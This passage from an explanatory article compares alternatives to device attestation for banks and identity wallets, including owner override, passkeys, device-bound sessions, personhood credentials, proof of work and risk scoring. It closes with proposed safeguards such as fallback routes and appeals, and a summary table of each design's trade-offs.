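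In March, Johannsen wrote that technical work had only just begun and that the group had no public timetable. Publishers would also have to adapt their apps, though developers of government apps in Scandinavia were already considering it. *Federated Infrastructure Layer for Cross-Platform Device and Application Attestation* (Lu, 2026) proposes a broader system that would spread this work among many organisations and cover several platforms. The paper is an individual engineer's draft for the IETF, not a standard, and was due to expire on 22 November 2026.

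### Letting the owner change the answer

Owner override, the feature Schoen first sketched in 2002, would remove the need for anyone's approval. Suppose a bank accepts only stock Android, and a customer's phone runs GrapheneOS. With an override, the exchange would go like this:

1. The phone measures its software as usual and shows the owner the true result.
2. The owner, who has to be physically present, chooses to report stock Android instead.
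3. The protected hardware signs that description together with the bank's random challenge.
4. The bank finds a valid signature and an approved system, and accepts the phone.

Schoen wanted only the owner to be able to use the override, through a clear interface. Malware could not trigger it, and owners could still find out whether someone had altered their machines. A company could also keep relying on attestations from its employees' laptops, since the company owns the laptops.

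The customer owns the phone and could use the override, so the bank could not tell whether an attestation of stock Android came from a stock phone, an honest GrapheneOS user or a fraudster with an altered system. The attestation would still give the bank some protection against malware on an honest customer's phone, because the malware could not choose the false description by itself. But it would give no protection against fraudsters who use their own phones, and these fraudsters are a concern for a bank that opens accounts for strangers. A scammer might also talk a customer through the override.

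Banks would therefore probably ignore such attestations and ask for other evidence. That would suit critics who want attestation to protect only owners, but banks would still face the fraud they were trying to prevent.

A milder option, property-based attestation, would let owners reveal less without letting them lie. A phone could prove that it has this month's security fixes without identifying its operating system. This would answer part of EFF's complaint that people cannot decide which facts about their devices a server sees. *Turtles All The Way Down*, by McCune, Perrig and colleagues, mentions the technique as a possible privacy measure. Somebody would still have to certify which systems have the fixes, so the bank would again depend on an allowlist or an outside verifier.

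### Keys without a software check

Many thefts start with a stolen password or login session. A key in the customer's device can prevent both without requiring the device to attest anything about its operating system.

A passkey is a pair of keys that a phone, computer or password manager creates for one website. The site keeps the public key and sends a random challenge at each login. After the customer unlocks the device, it signs the challenge with the private key. The browser ties the signature to the site's address, so a passkey for the bank does not work on a fake site, even a convincing one.

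After the login, the bank's site usually recognises the customer by a cookie, a small piece of data in the browser. A criminal who copies the cookie can take over the session without the passkey. Chrome's Device Bound Session Credentials make the copy much less useful:

1. When the customer logs in, Chrome creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected hardware, such as a TPM.
2. The bank stores the public key and issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes.
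3. When the cookie expires, Chrome signs a challenge with the private key to get a new one.

If the cookie lasts five minutes, a thief who copies it to another computer has at most five minutes to use it. The thief cannot renew it, because the key is still in the customer's PC.

Malware that stays on that PC can use the key without copying it, so neither method protects a customer whose device a criminal controls. They also do nothing against fake accounts, since a script can create a new key for each one at no cost. A bank that uses them against stolen logins can accept any operating system with a suitable browser and offer everyone else another way to log in.

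Owners keep this freedom only if websites do not request attestation. WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys, lets a site request an attestation of the security key or other device that holds the passkey. The attestation normally identifies the device's model and does not cover the phone's operating system, but a bank that accepts only certain models has created another allowlist.

Passkeys can also protect an identity wallet. wwWallet, the browser-based finalist in Germany's wallet competition, uses a WebAuthn extension that lets a passkey produce a secret for encrypting the wallet's contents. Yubico's *Platform independent digital identity for all* reports that wwWallet has worked on all major platforms since Apple added the extension in iOS 18. Yubico sells security keys, so it has an interest in this approach. The encryption protects stored data, but an altered browser could still misuse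 whatever the user unlocks.

### One credential per person

Personhood credentials could limit people to one account each, which passkeys cannot do because anyone can make as many passkeys as they like. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed them in *Personhood credentials* as a way for people to show websites that they are human without revealing who they are.

An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that someone is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. The person's phone then stores a credential based on a secret number. In one possible design, the phone calculates a separate pseudonym for each service, much as a TPM can with Direct Anonymous Attestation:

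pseudonym = H(secret || name of the service)

H is a hash function, as in a TPM. The phone also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the service that the issuer certified the secret but does not reveal the secret. The bank can therefore recognise a returning person and refuse a second account, but cannot match the pseudonym it receives with the one a social network receives.

With a limit of five accounts per phone, a fraudster who wants 10,000 accounts needs 2,000 phones. With one account per credential, the fraudster needs credentials from 10,000 people and cannot reuse a credential at a service that has banned it. People can still sell or lend their credentials, or give them to an AI agent. The service can tell that a person once obtained the credential, but not whether a person is using it now.

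A service that relies on these credentials no longer has to check the phone's operating system, but the issuer gains power. It can refuse people without documents or withdraw a credential that someone needs for many services. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who do not exist. Several issuers would make people less dependent on any one of them, but a service that accepted credentials from five might have to let each person open five accounts.

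World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, already issues a credential of this kind. To get one, people let a device called the Orb photograph their irises so that World can check that they have not signed up before. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to temporarily stop collecting this data. People who object to an iris scan may prefer using an approved phone.

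### Proof of work and risk scoring

A website can also require each visit to use some computing time. In a proof-of-work check, the site sends a random number, and the browser searches for a second number that makes the hash of the two begin with, for example, 20 zero bits. Each attempt has a one in 2²⁰ chance of success, so the browser needs about a million attempts on average. The site can check the answer by computing one hash.

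Suppose a cheap phone can try a million answers to the puzzle per second, while a rented processor core can try ten million and costs 2 cents an hour. The phone's owner waits about a second per visit, and a bot operator pays about 58 cents for a million visits. That expense may slow down someone who copies whole websites, but it won't stop someone who could steal 2,000 euros. A harder puzzle would mostly lengthen the wait for people with slow phones.

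Risk scoring uses what the bank already knows, such as whether the payee is new or the amount is unusual for that customer. It works with any operating system and can catch fraud from a phone that passes attestation. It can also block payments from honest customers who are travelling or have just moved house. The bank sets the rules, and customers rarely learn which one stopped their payment.

### Attestation for the user's benefit

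Attestation can also give users evidence about their own devices or about the servers that handle their data. McCune and colleagues pointed out that when a bank detects malware on a customer's computer, it has no secure way to warn the customer through that computer, because the malware controls the screen and can display a message that everything is fine.

McCune and colleagues proposed the iTurtle, a small keyring device that would plug into a computer and check its software. It would show a green light if the software was acceptable and a red light if it was not. Users could change their software freely and would not have to report it to anyone. The proposal left several problems open, including how the device would distinguish an update from an attack and why users should trust the company that made it.

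GrapheneOS's Auditor app lets an owner check one phone with another. The two phones exchange a challenge and an attestation as QR codes. The first check relies on the certificate chain, which a reply in the GrapheneOS forum thread *How does attestation work* calls weak verification. Later checks rely on pinning, which requires the attestation to come from the same key in the checked phone's hardware. The owner decides what to do with the result, so the check doesn't lock anyone out of a service, but it does require a supported phone.

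A bank that pins its customers' phones wouldn't need a list of approved operating systems. It could register a customer's phone in a branch, record the boot key, and ask for more proof only if the key changes. The bank could then accept even a copy of GrapheneOS that the customer built. Criminals could still register their own phones, and the bank would learn little about a phone with an unlocked bootloader, which has no boot key to compare.

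Apple's Private Cloud Compute applies attestation to servers. The system handles requests to Apple's AI features that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect and records each version in a public log. Before sending a request, the iPhone checks the server's attestation and encrypts the data so that only servers running a logged version can read it. If Apple secretly installed software that stored people's requests, the iPhone should not send them.

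This protects users' data and has no direct effect on fraud. Apple still writes the software, makes the hardware and controls the keys behind the attestation, so users must trust it not to tamper with its own machines. Researchers may find a fault in a published version, but iPhone owners cannot set their phones to trust someone else's servers instead.

### Safeguards for services that keep attestation

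Some services will still want a strict device check, but rules could limit the harm to owners. In 2003 Intel drafted a policy on owners' choice for LaGrande, its trusted computing technology. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, found useful best practices in the policy but argued that it could not prevent abuse, even if owners had to opt in. Duties on the services that demand attestation would protect owners more than promises from chip makers, because the pressure on owners comes from those services.

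**A fallback route** should place little burden on honest customers without giving fraudsters an easy way in. Some banks issue a card reader that displays the amount and the payee on its own screen, so an altered phone or PC cannot hide a changed payment. The customer can then use any operating system. EU law already requires a fallback for identity wallets. Public and private services must remain available through other existing means of identification and may not disadvantage people without a wallet.

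**Requiring attestation only for high-risk actions** would reduce the number of people affected. Suppose 40,000 of a bank's customers have phones that fail the check. If the bank requires attestation at every login, all of them lose access to the app. If it requires attestation only for large payments to new payees, and 2% of customers make one in a given month, about 800 of them need another way to approve the payment that month.

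Such limits can be challenged later. In the EU's wallet design, the app proves that it is genuine only to the organisations that issue credentials, not to relying parties such as shops and websites, which makes the proof harder to use for tracking. In *The two EU Wallet Unit Attestations*, Verheul (2026) lists this restriction as an issue and suggests making the proof available to some relying parties.

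**Published criteria** would let developers of an alternative system find out what requirements they must meet. The Swiss conditions for swiyu are an example. ageverification.dev's *production hardening guide v3.8* asks countries that deploy the EU's age-verification app to document their decision on device checks and keep it proportionate to the threat and to the range of phones they want to support. According to Hochschule Bochum, Germany's interior ministry will leave Play Integrity out of the national wallet if an evaluation finds no "significant additional security benefit". By contrast, ASN Bank's customers learned from replies to individual complaints why their payments had been blocked.

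**An appeal** should be able to change the result. Several ASN customers posted almost identical replies they had received, saying the payment service was looking into supporting other systems but could not promise anything. A better procedure would let a customer or developer submit evidence, such as a system's boot key and update record, and would require an answer with reasons by a deadline. EU data protection law gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but it is uncertain whether this covers a bank refusing a payment because of the phone's operating system.

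These safeguards can accompany any of the designs, and a bank can combine several designs.

| Design | Abuse it can still stop | Whom it can still exclude | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider allowlist | Emulators, unlocked phones and unknown systems | Users of unlisted or home-made systems | The bank; Google for most hardware keys |
| UnifiedAttestation | The same, if reviewers are careful | Users of systems the group has not certified | Member companies, and banks that choose to rely on them |
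| Owner override | Some malware on honest customers' devices | Nobody because of their software, if the bank still accepts the attestation | The owner |
| Passkeys and device-bound sessions | Phishing and stolen login sessions | People without a suitable device or browser, if there is no other login | The owner, unless the site restricts models |
| Personhood credentials | Large numbers of accounts per person | People whom issuers cannot or will not certify | Issuers, and the services that choose them |
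| Proof of work | Very cheap mass requests | People with slow devices | The website |
| Risk scoring | Unusual payments and account activity | Honest people with unusual behaviour | The bank |
| Auditor | Undetected changes to the user's own phone | People without a supported phone | The owner |
| Private Cloud Compute | Secret changes to server software | People without a supported Apple device | Apple, with outside researchers checking |
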